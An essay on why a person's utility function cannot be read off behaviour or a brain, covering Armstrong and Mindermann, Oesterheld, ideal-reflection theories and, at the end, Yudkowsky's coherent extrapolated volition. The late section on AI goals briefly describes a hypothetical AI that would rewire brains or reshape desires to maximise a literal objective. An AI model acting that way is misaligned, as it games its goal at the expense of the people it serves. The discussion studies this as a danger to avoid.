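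But with a small change, the first account still fits his behaviour. Perhaps he enjoys taking pills on Sundays, or wants his wife to see him try. In the extreme case, his reward function gives 1 to the action he actually takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, so he is perfectly rational whatever he does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including everything the man would say if asked, so observing more of his behaviour can't help the observer choose between the accounts.

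| Planner | Reward function | What would benefit him |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | High for smoking and for saying he wants to quit | Cheap cigarettes |
| Gives later effects a fifth of their weight | High for pleasure, higher for health | Help with quitting |
| Follows a fixed rule | Zero for everything | Nothing |
| Reverses every reward, then gives later effects a fifth of their weight | High for displeasure, higher for illness | Making him ill |

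The last row is the second row with two minus signs added. Reversing both what he wants and how he pursues it leaves his behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity is far worse than the arbitrary zero and unit of von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, because changing the zero or unit never changes which outcome he prefers, while these two accounts fit his behaviour equally well and imply opposite ways of treating him.

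A helper also can't choose an outcome that is sure to be close to the best. Suppose the best outcome on the smoker's utility function scores 10, the worst scores 0, and the helper brings about one that scores 7. That outcome falls 3 short of the best if the function is right, and 7 short if the reversed function is right. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so at least one must be 5 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

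### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory is not enough to separate what a person wants from the errors they make. Scientists normally choose the simplest of the infinitely many theories that fit any data, which would seem to count against a needlessly complicated theory, such as that a smoker secretly longs to be ill.

They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy has a million lines. Adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward function turns any pair that fits him into a program for his policy. If this takes ten lines, every such pair needs at least 999,990 lines, because a shorter pair would give a shorter program for the policy. But the million-line program plus, say, ten lines that set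 all rewards to zero describes him as a man who wants nothing and follows a rule. This description is therefore within about 20 lines of the shortest possible. So is the description of him as a man who always wants exactly what he does.

Reversing both the wants and the planner also makes a program only slightly longer. The account on which the smoker wants to be ill is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

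Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every error. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced their bids for goods. A complete account of what these people wanted would have to separate the bias from the real value in each bid, and explain why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This greater complexity is only a conjecture, but even if the sensible account were exactly as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

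The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account took a single character, but only if they already knew which account was sensible.

A more interesting objection is that the shortest program for the smoker's policy may well work by simulating a weak-willed man who wants to quit. The account on which he wants nothing would then contain this whole simulation, merely labelled a rule. It seems perverse to say that such a man has no wants when the program that produces his behaviour includes something that functions exactly like a want. This objection relies on how the behaviour comes about, rather than on behaviour and simplicity.

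### Looking at the mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, whose hand will beat Bob's unless he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls his bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. In this situation the two goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call.

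If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. That would seem to settle what she wants, provided the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brain signals have no labels, so researchers would have to work out what each one represents, usually from the situations in which it appears and the behaviour that follows.

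Knowing the mechanism would still rule out many explanations of a person's behavior. If the smoker stopped buying a brand as soon as he heard it was contaminated, a stored habit could not explain this. He would have to be using some representation of what smoking leads to. Tests like the two-step task can show whether someone is acting from habit or from a plan.

Suppose neuroscientists found one circuit that becomes active when a smoker sees a cigarette and makes him light it, and another that becomes active when he thinks about his lungs and holds him back. They could measure both and change his behaviour by stimulating either. They would still need a reason to call the first an error and the second a want, because the recordings and the effects of stimulation would be the same if he wanted to smoke and the second circuit produced an irrational fear of illness.

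An action isn't necessarily an error because it comes from habit. A person who drives home by the same route every day avoids having to plan, and her brain may even have estimated that planning isn't worth the effort. Addiction isn't just habit overruling plans either, since an addict may plan carefully to get a drink. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, used the two-step task and found that planning had an average weight of 0.63. People with severe disorders did not rely on planning significantly less than people with mild ones.

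### What could justify calling something an error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that, with a few of these and enough data, the observer could work out the rest.

Computer scientists often assume that people's errors are random, so that they choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption gives the wrong answer for the smoker. If he preferred not smoking strongly enough to slip up only 27% of the time, the chance of his smoking on 20 occasions in a row would be less than one in 200 billion. Someone using this method would therefore conclude that he wants to smoke. Owain Evans and colleagues had more success by estimating particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, together with the person's preferences. But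 they had to decide beforehand which patterns to count as biases.

An alternative is to believe the smoker when he says he wants to quit. Mathematically, though, speech is just another action, and a man who wanted to smoke and to seem health-conscious might say the same thing. If he also says it in private, buys nicotine patches and is angry with himself after each cigarette, then by ordinary standards we have good evidence that he means it. But we are still assuming that what he says when calm reveals his wants better than what he does with a cigarette in front of him.

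His statements may also conflict with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. We could give priority to the answers a person would give in the best conditions, as theories of reflective endorsement do, but someone then has to decide which conditions are best.

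Biology might provide a more objective standard. A heart that fails to pump blood is malfunctioning whatever anyone thinks of it, because hearts evolved to pump blood. Perhaps a choice is an error when some part of the brain fails to do what it evolved to do. Smoking would plausibly count as an error by this standard, since nicotine acts on reward circuits that evolved to respond to other things. Some apparent biases might not count as errors, if they were efficient shortcuts in the environments where our ancestors lived.

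However, a couple who use contraception because they don't want children also defeat the function of something that evolved, and few people would say they are mistaken about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this approach because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's "goals", which they clearly are not. Biological function can help explain where a want came from, but it doesn't show whose want it is or whether the person would be better off without it.

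The most promising reply starts from the fact that people usually agree about what other people want. Nearly everyone who knew the smoker would say that he wants to quit but is weak-willed, and nobody would say that he wants to be ill. Since observers can't learn this from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. If we could state these assumptions, we could apply them to everyone.

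The agreement has limits, since Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions therefore identify some errors fairly reliably, such as overpaying for electricity, but don't settle whether others, such as Allais's choices, are errors at all. A utility function defined by these assumptions would have gaps where people's standards differ, and filling a gap would mean favouring one standard.

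Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what an observer can infer, and does not prove that the smoker has no real wants. A realist can hold that he wants to quit, that this is a fact about his mind, and that we know it because we are similar to him. Someone who doubts this could reply that if two accounts match on everything he would ever do and every event in his brain, they differ only in how they describe him. Either way, anyone who wants to help him has to choose a description first.

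### Oesterheld's rule for physical systems

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes such assumptions explicit and applies them to any physical object. He imagines a world made of cells that change according to fixed rules, like the squares in a simple computer simulation. Nothing in this world comes labelled as an agent or a want. For any structure *s*, meaning a particular arrangement of cells at a particular time, he proposes to calculate how probable it is that the structure has utility function *u*:

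*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability from evidence. *P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the utility function before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler functions. *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a nearly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would choose to put this structure into the world. *P*(*s*) is the overall probability of the structure, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all the utility functions add up to 1.

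The second of these terms replaces the question "What does this structure want?" with "What would someone who chose to create it have wanted?" A person might well install a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees if they wanted that temperature, but not if they wanted the room as cold as possible. The term therefore excludes the reversed account, in which the thermostat hates 20 degrees and pursues its goals backwards. It also gives little credit for goals that almost any structure would serve. For example, objects generally increase disorder, so a particular object doing so is no evidence that it wants to.

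The rule is much less decisive for the smoker. Suppose that before considering him we give "wants to smoke" a probability of 0.4 and "wants to be healthy" 0.6. Someone who wanted smoking to happen would choose to create a man like him 4 times in a million, and someone who wanted a healthy man would do so 3 times in a million, since he at least keeps trying to quit. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the probabilities are 47% for smoking and 53% for health. If the rate for smoking were 5 in a million instead of 4, the probabilities would be 53% for smoking and 47% for health. Oesterheld acknowledges that these probabilities are ultimately subjective and that nobody can measure them as they could for dice.

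Assuming that people are nearly rational also makes it harder to recognize the errors we hoped to remove. A weak-willed man is poorly suited to the goal of being healthy, so the more often he fails to quit an unhealthy habit, the less likely the rule makes it seem that he wants to. And since natural selection produced bodies and brains that are good at reproducing, the rule might assign people a strong desire for descendants even if they don't want any.

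A utility function tailored to value exactly the smoker's actions would fit him better than either of the others. Oesterheld relies on the preference for simplicity to exclude it, but he does not specify the probabilities precisely enough to show that this works. June Ku's proposal, which also chooses among interpretations of a brain, faces the same problem. Oesterheld's rule is also impossible to compute, because it requires considering every possible utility function and finding the shortest program for each.

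He does not go on to select the most probable utility function. He defines the structure's welfare as the average of all of them, weighted by probability:

*U* = Σ *P*(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*),

where *h* is the entire history of the world and the sum covers every possible *u*. If each of the smoker's two utility functions scores 1 when he gets what it favours and 0 otherwise, quitting is worth 0.53 and smoking 0.47. But doubling the numbers in the smoking function would make smoking worth 0.94, although the doubled function represents the same preferences. Adding utilities across different people raises this problem of scale, and here it arises within one man.

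An average like this normally expresses uncertainty about some true value. Oesterheld says there is no true value here, because only the physical structure exists and we imagine the real utility function behind it. On his view, no discovery about the smoker's brain could show that the 53% should have been 100%, unless it also changed our minds about what someone who wanted a healthy man would choose to create.

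## Utility as what a person would want after ideal reflection

Someone who cannot tell which of the smoker's wants are errors could ask what the smoker would want if he knew all the facts and had thought everything through. Many philosophers define what is good for a person this way. They specify an idealisation, such as better information, reasoning or circumstances, and ask what she would prefer after it. If these ideal preferences obeyed the axioms, they would give her a utility function that did not reflect her mistakes.

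John Stuart Mill suggested a similar test in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says this test helped inspire the modern accounts, which apply it to one person's preferences between the lives she might lead.

### Making judgements and principles fit

John Rawls described the best-known method of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she changes whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgements all agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

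Suppose a man thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save his expensive suit. He also thinks it is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to a charity that would save a child abroad, and he sees no moral difference between the two cases. These three judgements conflict, and Peter Singer famously used the conflict to argue for giving to charity. The man can reach equilibrium by giving the money away, by deciding that distance matters or, less plausibly, by deciding that it is acceptable to let the child drown.

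In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person only removes inconsistencies from the judgements they began with. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may end up with completely different views. Rawls favoured the wide version but doubted that anyone could finish it.

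Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs fit together does not make them credible, since the judgements a person starts with may be prejudices. Knight replies that wide reflection exposes those prejudices to every relevant argument. But he allows that someone who began with a firm enough commitment to killing at random might still have it after this reflection.

On a full-information account, by contrast, what matters is what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The man with the suit could learn everything about charities and still hold all three judgements, so full information need not bring him to equilibrium. He could also reach equilibrium while badly misinformed about what charities do. The two ideas also have different purposes. Rawls offered reflective equilibrium as a way to justify moral judgements, and someone who uses it can believe those judgements are true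 or false whatever anyone thinks. Defenders of full-information accounts usually claim that something is good for a person because she would want it if she were fully informed.

### Six accounts of ideal wants

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. For example, she would have to know that the parents of small children sleep badly and also feel in advance what it is like to be that tired. Sidgwick thought this definition still left something out, because calling a thing good also seems to imply that reason requires us to want it.

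In 1979 Brandt proposed a more practical procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of information that could affect her wants. She may use only logic, the science of her day and other publicly available evidence, and nobody tells her what to value. A want is rational if she would have it after this process. For example, a woman whose parents punished her for playing might still feel uneasy whenever she relaxes. Her unease is irrational if it would fade once she had reminded herself often enough that nobody will punish her now.

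Critics replied that almost any want might conceivably fade if a person repeated the right facts often enough. Brandt answered that a want is irrational only if it actually would fade. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this distinction because both versions are hypothetical. That seems too harsh, since we can conceive of a glass breaking when it lands on a pillow even though it would not break.

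In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi was a utilitarian and wanted society to satisfy people's true preferences instead of the ones their behaviour reveals. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. This exclusion is a separate moral rule, since a calm and well-informed person may still be sadistic.

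Being well informed can change what a person wants. Someone who already knows a city has no wish to buy a guidebook, but a lost tourist may still have reason to buy one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the idealised person as an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her, who made no errors in reasoning, would want her to want it in her actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His ideal self is not ill and has no particular wish to drink water, but would want Lonnie to drink it.

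David Lewis began his "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) by separating wanting from valuing. An addict may want a drug and wish that he didn't, so Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it. In his theory, something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Sobel points out that this requires a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Lewis's "we" means the speaker and people like him, so his theory defines what is valuable for a group rather than what is good for one person.

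In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith combines advice with something close to reflective equilibrium. His fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that she has made as coherent as she can. On his account, a person has a reason to do whatever her fully rational self would want her to do in her situation, but only if every other fully rational agent would agree. If they would not all agree, Smith concludes that there are no such reasons. Railton's account does not require this agreement, so a person's ideal preferences can guide her even if nobody else's would match them.

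### Why corrected wants might have more authority

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives everyday examples that make idealising attractive. A thirsty man wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns it is poison. Someone wants to see a man in a courtroom hanged, then learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In each case the want disappears, and the person regards this as an improvement.

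These examples suggest a general argument. Many of our wants rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning. When we discover that a want rests on such an error, we usually disown it, so we already give our better-informed wants authority over our worse-informed ones. The wants we would have without any such errors should therefore have the most authority.

The last step is the weakest. The thirsty man has to learn only one fact, and he wants to quench his thirst both before and after he learns it. It does not follow that he should defer to a version of himself who has learned a million facts and cares about different things.

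A harder case is a mother who will probably die without a blood transfusion but refuses it because she is a Jehovah's Witness and believes that God forbids it. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that she is wrong. She might well agree that if God did not forbid transfusions, she would want one so that she could bring up her children. By her own standards, her refusal then rests on a false belief, and it is plausible to conclude, as the argument does, that the transfusion would be better for her.

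But the six accounts do not all clearly give that answer. Harsanyi would probably say that her true preference is for the transfusion. Brandt allows her only logic and publicly available evidence, and since these may not settle what God forbids, her refusal could survive cognitive psychotherapy. Railton's adviser would have to consider that she will still have her faith when she wakes up, may think she has sinned and may lose her friends, because false beliefs that she will go on holding are part of her actual situation. The adviser might still want her to accept the blood, since she would be alive to recover.

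Ideal preferences may also give other people little authority to overrule a person's actual choice. A doctor who overruled the mother by appealing to what she would ideally want would be relying on his own view of the fact they disagree about. Many legal systems let a competent adult refuse even life-saving treatment. Someone can accept that the mother's ideal preferences determine what is good for her and still think that she should decide.

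### Enoch's watch

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges philosophers who think that wants make things good to explain why they use ideal wants instead of actual ones. He compares idealising a person to charging a watch's battery and cleaning its mechanism. We do this so that the watch will show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, there would be no reason to improve it. Similarly, if a person's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why they need improving. If better information helps her to discover what is good for her, then those things were already good for her before she wanted them.

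Enoch thinks that more plausible results are not enough to justify appealing to ideal wants, because a theory adjusted to give the right results needs some other reason for its adjustments. Lewis had appealed to ordinary deliberation, in which we try to imagine our options vividly when we are unsure what to choose. Enoch answers that we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is a truth about value to find. He concedes that his objection does not defeat philosophers who openly propose to replace this ordinary idea of value with a new one.

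Sobel answers with a test for finding someone's favourite ice cream. The experimenters clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can design the test without knowing which flavour she will prefer. Their precautions help her learn what each flavour tastes like, not how good it is. Sobel argues that information about a life has the same purpose. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get.

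Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a test whose results nobody can know. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's explanation works well for idealisations that give a person a more accurate picture of her options, as Sidgwick's and Lewis's do. It provides less support for requiring her desires to be coherent, as Smith does, because someone can see two options with perfect accuracy and still have conflicting desires about them. Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the very different roles idealisation can play in theories of this kind.

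### One adviser for every life

Sobel had made one of the main objections to idealising fifteen years before this defence of it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that the approach is unworkable because nobody could accurately forecast every possible life. For example, an adviser who had already experienced many first kisses could not experience another the way someone who has never kissed anyone would.

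The adviser could try living each life in turn, but memories of the earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end. But she would then remember both a monk's contempt for luxury and a banker's love of it, and it is unclear which attitude she should use to compare their lives. Reading descriptions of the lives would avoid both problems, but descriptions may not convey what the lives are like. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

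Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar objection about choices that would turn someone into a different kind of person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains how such choices differ from Sobel's choice between ice creams. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity each require and encourage different feelings. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so much between them that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

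Rosati also doubts that a person has reason to care what such an adviser wants. For example, a woman may bluntly tell her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how they feel, and so may want her to stop. If the woman has no empathy, this advice may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's recommendation means to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also thinks that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so neglect her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among her current motives.

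Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments do not affect accounts on which the adviser knows everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This is a good reply if the aim is to improve ordinary decisions. A woman can learn a lot about being a doctor or a teacher by talking to people who have been both. But she will not be capable of understanding some lives well enough to compare them, and her ideal preferences would then leave those lives unranked.

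In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some ordinary choices also have this problem. A woman deciding whether to have her first child cannot know what it will be like for her, and having the child may change what she cares about most. Other parents can tell her how they feel, but their reports may not show how she would feel. An ideal adviser would know what having the child would be like for her, but would still need some set of values to judge by.

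Suppose that if the woman has no child, she will rate her childless life at 8 and parenthood at 5. If she has a child, she will rate parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 4. She will be glad of her choice either way. The adviser can't conclude from the 9 that parenthood is better, because each of her two future selves rates on a scale with its own zero and unit. The adviser could use the woman's present values, but those are the values she would give up as a parent. Paul suggests that such a person should instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

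Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the opposite pattern, in which someone knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that we risk contradicting ourselves if we hold both that a person's preferences determine which of two lives is better for him and that his desires determine which things are good for him.

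### The same facts in different words

Velleman argues against Brandt that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how she represents them. There are many vivid ways to describe a life, in words or in pictures, and no obvious way to decide which is correct.

In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues found that people's choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer depended on whether they read about survival or deaths. Some read that 90 out of 100 patients survive surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 survive radiation and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths, so that 10 patients die during surgery or soon afterwards and none die during radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

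An ideal adviser could notice that both versions are equivalent and find a preference that she is happy with under either. This works well for survival figures, because both versions are easy to list and compare. It is less helpful for a whole life, since a biography and a film of the same life may both be accurate and still leave someone with different feelings about it. Seeing both might not help, because whichever came last might affect her more. A defender of ideal preferences would then have to choose the order or accept that some of the person's ideal preferences depend on it.

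### When one person's ideal selves disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalised this problem in a 2021 essay. If someone had a utility function written in her brain, we could read it, then give her more information and intelligence while making sure that her values stayed the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such function, only a tangle of wants, habits and beliefs. If he is right, idealisation has to produce a person's true values, so we cannot check a procedure by whether it preserves them.

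Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This creature wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light, for reasons no human can understand. He would rather create a world of happy puppies. The creature tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and he has no obvious way to tell whether it has seen something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about.

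A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist can regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterward she would say it had opened her eyes. Someone has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading this book.

The facts alone may not show which procedure for ideal reflection is best. Carlsmith finds full information the most natural choice, since a person who has it knows all the facts. But knowing them does not show her how to settle conflicts between her wants, or why she should trust what she wants when calm over what she wants when moved. Requiring her to be calm, empathetic or consistent already involves a judgement about which wants matter.

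She could instead use the procedure that she favours now, but she may be torn between several, and she may be wrong about the one she prefers. If she approves of a way of reflecting and then learns that it would make her stop caring about her friends, she could reasonably take that as a reason to reject it. It is also unclear why her wants about how to reflect should overrule all her other wants, since a want about wants, such as the addict's wish not to want the drug, is still a want.

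If a person chooses a reflection procedure by asking which one she would favour after ideal reflection, her reasoning is circular, because she must already know which reflection is ideal. Requiring a procedure to lead to values that endorse it does not help much, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might endorse the brainwashing.

Evidence suggests that real people have this problem too. Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection could affect where she ended up. Knight describes a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral questions influenced professional philosophers' answers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. These philosophers had not considered every argument, so the study does not show what would happen in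 ideal conditions, but it does not support the hope that more reflection will remove the influence of order.

Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that reasonable procedures might all lead to the same values, though nobody knows whether they would. The second is that some disagreement might not matter. Some men are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from others. Similarly, hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so she can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. This second reply is convincing, and it would also apply to poison, confusing electricity tariffs and probably smoking, but it doesn't help her with choices on which her ideal selves disagree.

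Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her possible ideal selves as advisers rather than authorities. She can ask what each would want and why. She may trust a slightly wiser version of herself more than a vastly enhanced one. But when they disagree, she partly creates her values by choosing which to follow. On this view, some of her ideal preferences do not exist until she makes such choices, so no measurement or calculation could find them beforehand.

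### Whether ideal preferences would obey the axioms

Even if all of someone's ideal selves agreed, their preferences might not form a utility function. Reflection seems most likely to remove violations of transitivity. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and loses money by paying to swap tickets. She will probably want to change these preferences once she notices the circle. But she can break it by reversing any one of the three, and each change gives her a different favourite city.

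Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose that after long reflection a woman still does not prefer a career in law to one in music, or music to law. This might mean that she finds them exactly equal. But if a law firm then offers her an extra $1,000 a year, she prefers the improved offer to the original one and still does not prefer it to music. If law and music had the same utility, then

*u*(law + $1,000) > *u*(law) = *u*(music),

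and she would have to prefer the improved offer to music. Joseph Raz and other philosophers conclude from such cases that some options are incomparable. More reflection might reveal a preference that the woman had not noticed, but nothing guarantees this. Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner, who knows everything about the cake and the fruit, may be in the same position.

Several utility functions can represent her preferences where one cannot.

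| | Law | Law + $1,000 | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Second function | 6 | 7 | 10 |

She prefers one option to another only when both functions give it the higher number. Both give the improved law offer a higher number than the original, but they rank music differently, so she has no preference there. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, under certain technical conditions, a set of utility functions can represent any preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not completeness. This could also describe a person whose ideal selves disagree. Each ideal self would contribute a function, and she could confidently rank only the options that all of them ranked the same way.

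A person might also reject independence after careful thought, as some people do after studying Allais's problem. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such people need not be making a mistake. On her view, a reasonable person may care not only about the average of a gamble's possible outcomes but also about how they are spread out, particularly how bad the worst one is.

Buchak's rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the square of the probability, and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, Allais's gambles score as follows:

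- A gives $1 million for certain, so it scores 1.
- B gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, so it scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D gives a 10% chance of $5 million, so it scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

Someone who follows this rule chooses A over B and D over C. No utility function is consistent with both choices if she averages utilities by probability. Her choices still depend on numbers assigned to outcomes, but anyone choosing gambles for her would also need to know how she weights probabilities.

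A philosopher could guarantee that ideal preferences can be represented by a utility function by defining ideal reflection so that it requires obeying the axioms. The woman choosing between law and music would then have to invent a ranking before her preferences counted as ideal. Someone who understood every argument for the independence axiom and still rejected it would, by definition, not have reflected enough.

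## Defining a utility function by extrapolating from a brain

A person's utility function can be defined by combining a brain scan with ideal reflection. Let *b* be a complete description of a woman's brain today, and let *R* be a fully specified procedure that computes, from such a description, what the brain's owner would want after reflecting in a certain way. Then *R*(*b*) is a utility function that depends on her brain, even though no part of her brain stores it. Someone has to choose *R*, because measuring her brain provides only *b*.

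The most detailed proposals of this kind come from people who wanted to know what goals to give a very powerful AI. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained why the brain's present signals would make a bad goal. A machine told to maximise pleasure, defined by the brain activity that produces it, might alter people's brains until lying still on the ground gave them as much pleasure as possible. A machine told to satisfy people's desires might do best by changing those desires into ones that are easier to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of ideal preferences instead, but philosophers had not stated those theories precisely enough to be programmed.

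### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's decision, and says that Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. To work out the volitions of everyone alive, an AI would start with a full readout of each person's brain, or an approximate model of each mind, and then predict the effect of four changes:

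- The person knows more, as Fred would if he knew what was in the boxes.
- The person thinks faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- The person is more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his brain shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Killing Steve is then not part of his volition.
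- The person has grown up further in the company of others, so the prediction has to include how people influence one another.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for how far such a prediction can be trusted. "Spread" is unpredictability. Fred's volition about bananas is spread out if he has a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow, depending on random events or on calculations too long to carry out. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he heard about the diamond, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would need years of education before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance, he could not understand it at all.

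The AI would then look for coherence, meaning wishes that many people's volitions share strongly, with little spread or muddle. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for volitions to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in filling their lives with them. By the end of the essay, he no longer thought the starting procedure had to contain these rules about influence.

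It is only a starting procedure because it would first work out what procedure people would prefer, and might then replace itself. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve it or stop the AI, but not change anything.

The proposal does not guarantee that anyone has a utility function. Yudkowsky writes that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", and he allows that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want. In that case, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing. The result could also depend on whether people's wishes are extrapolated or combined first, as a comment in the online discussion *CEV* points out. Suppose two neighbours both want to keep a park, but after reflection one would want a wilderness and the other a theatre. Extrapolating first leaves them with no agreement, while combining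 first would start the reflection from their shared wish to keep the park.

Yudkowsky's later account, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the changes to an individual to three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control. It presents the idea as a goal for a second advanced AI, after a simpler one has dealt with immediate dangers, because even "know more" is hard to define without value judgements. It also gives the example of someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. A helper could still let her choose from all three, ask what she would want once she knew her preferences were circular, or make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

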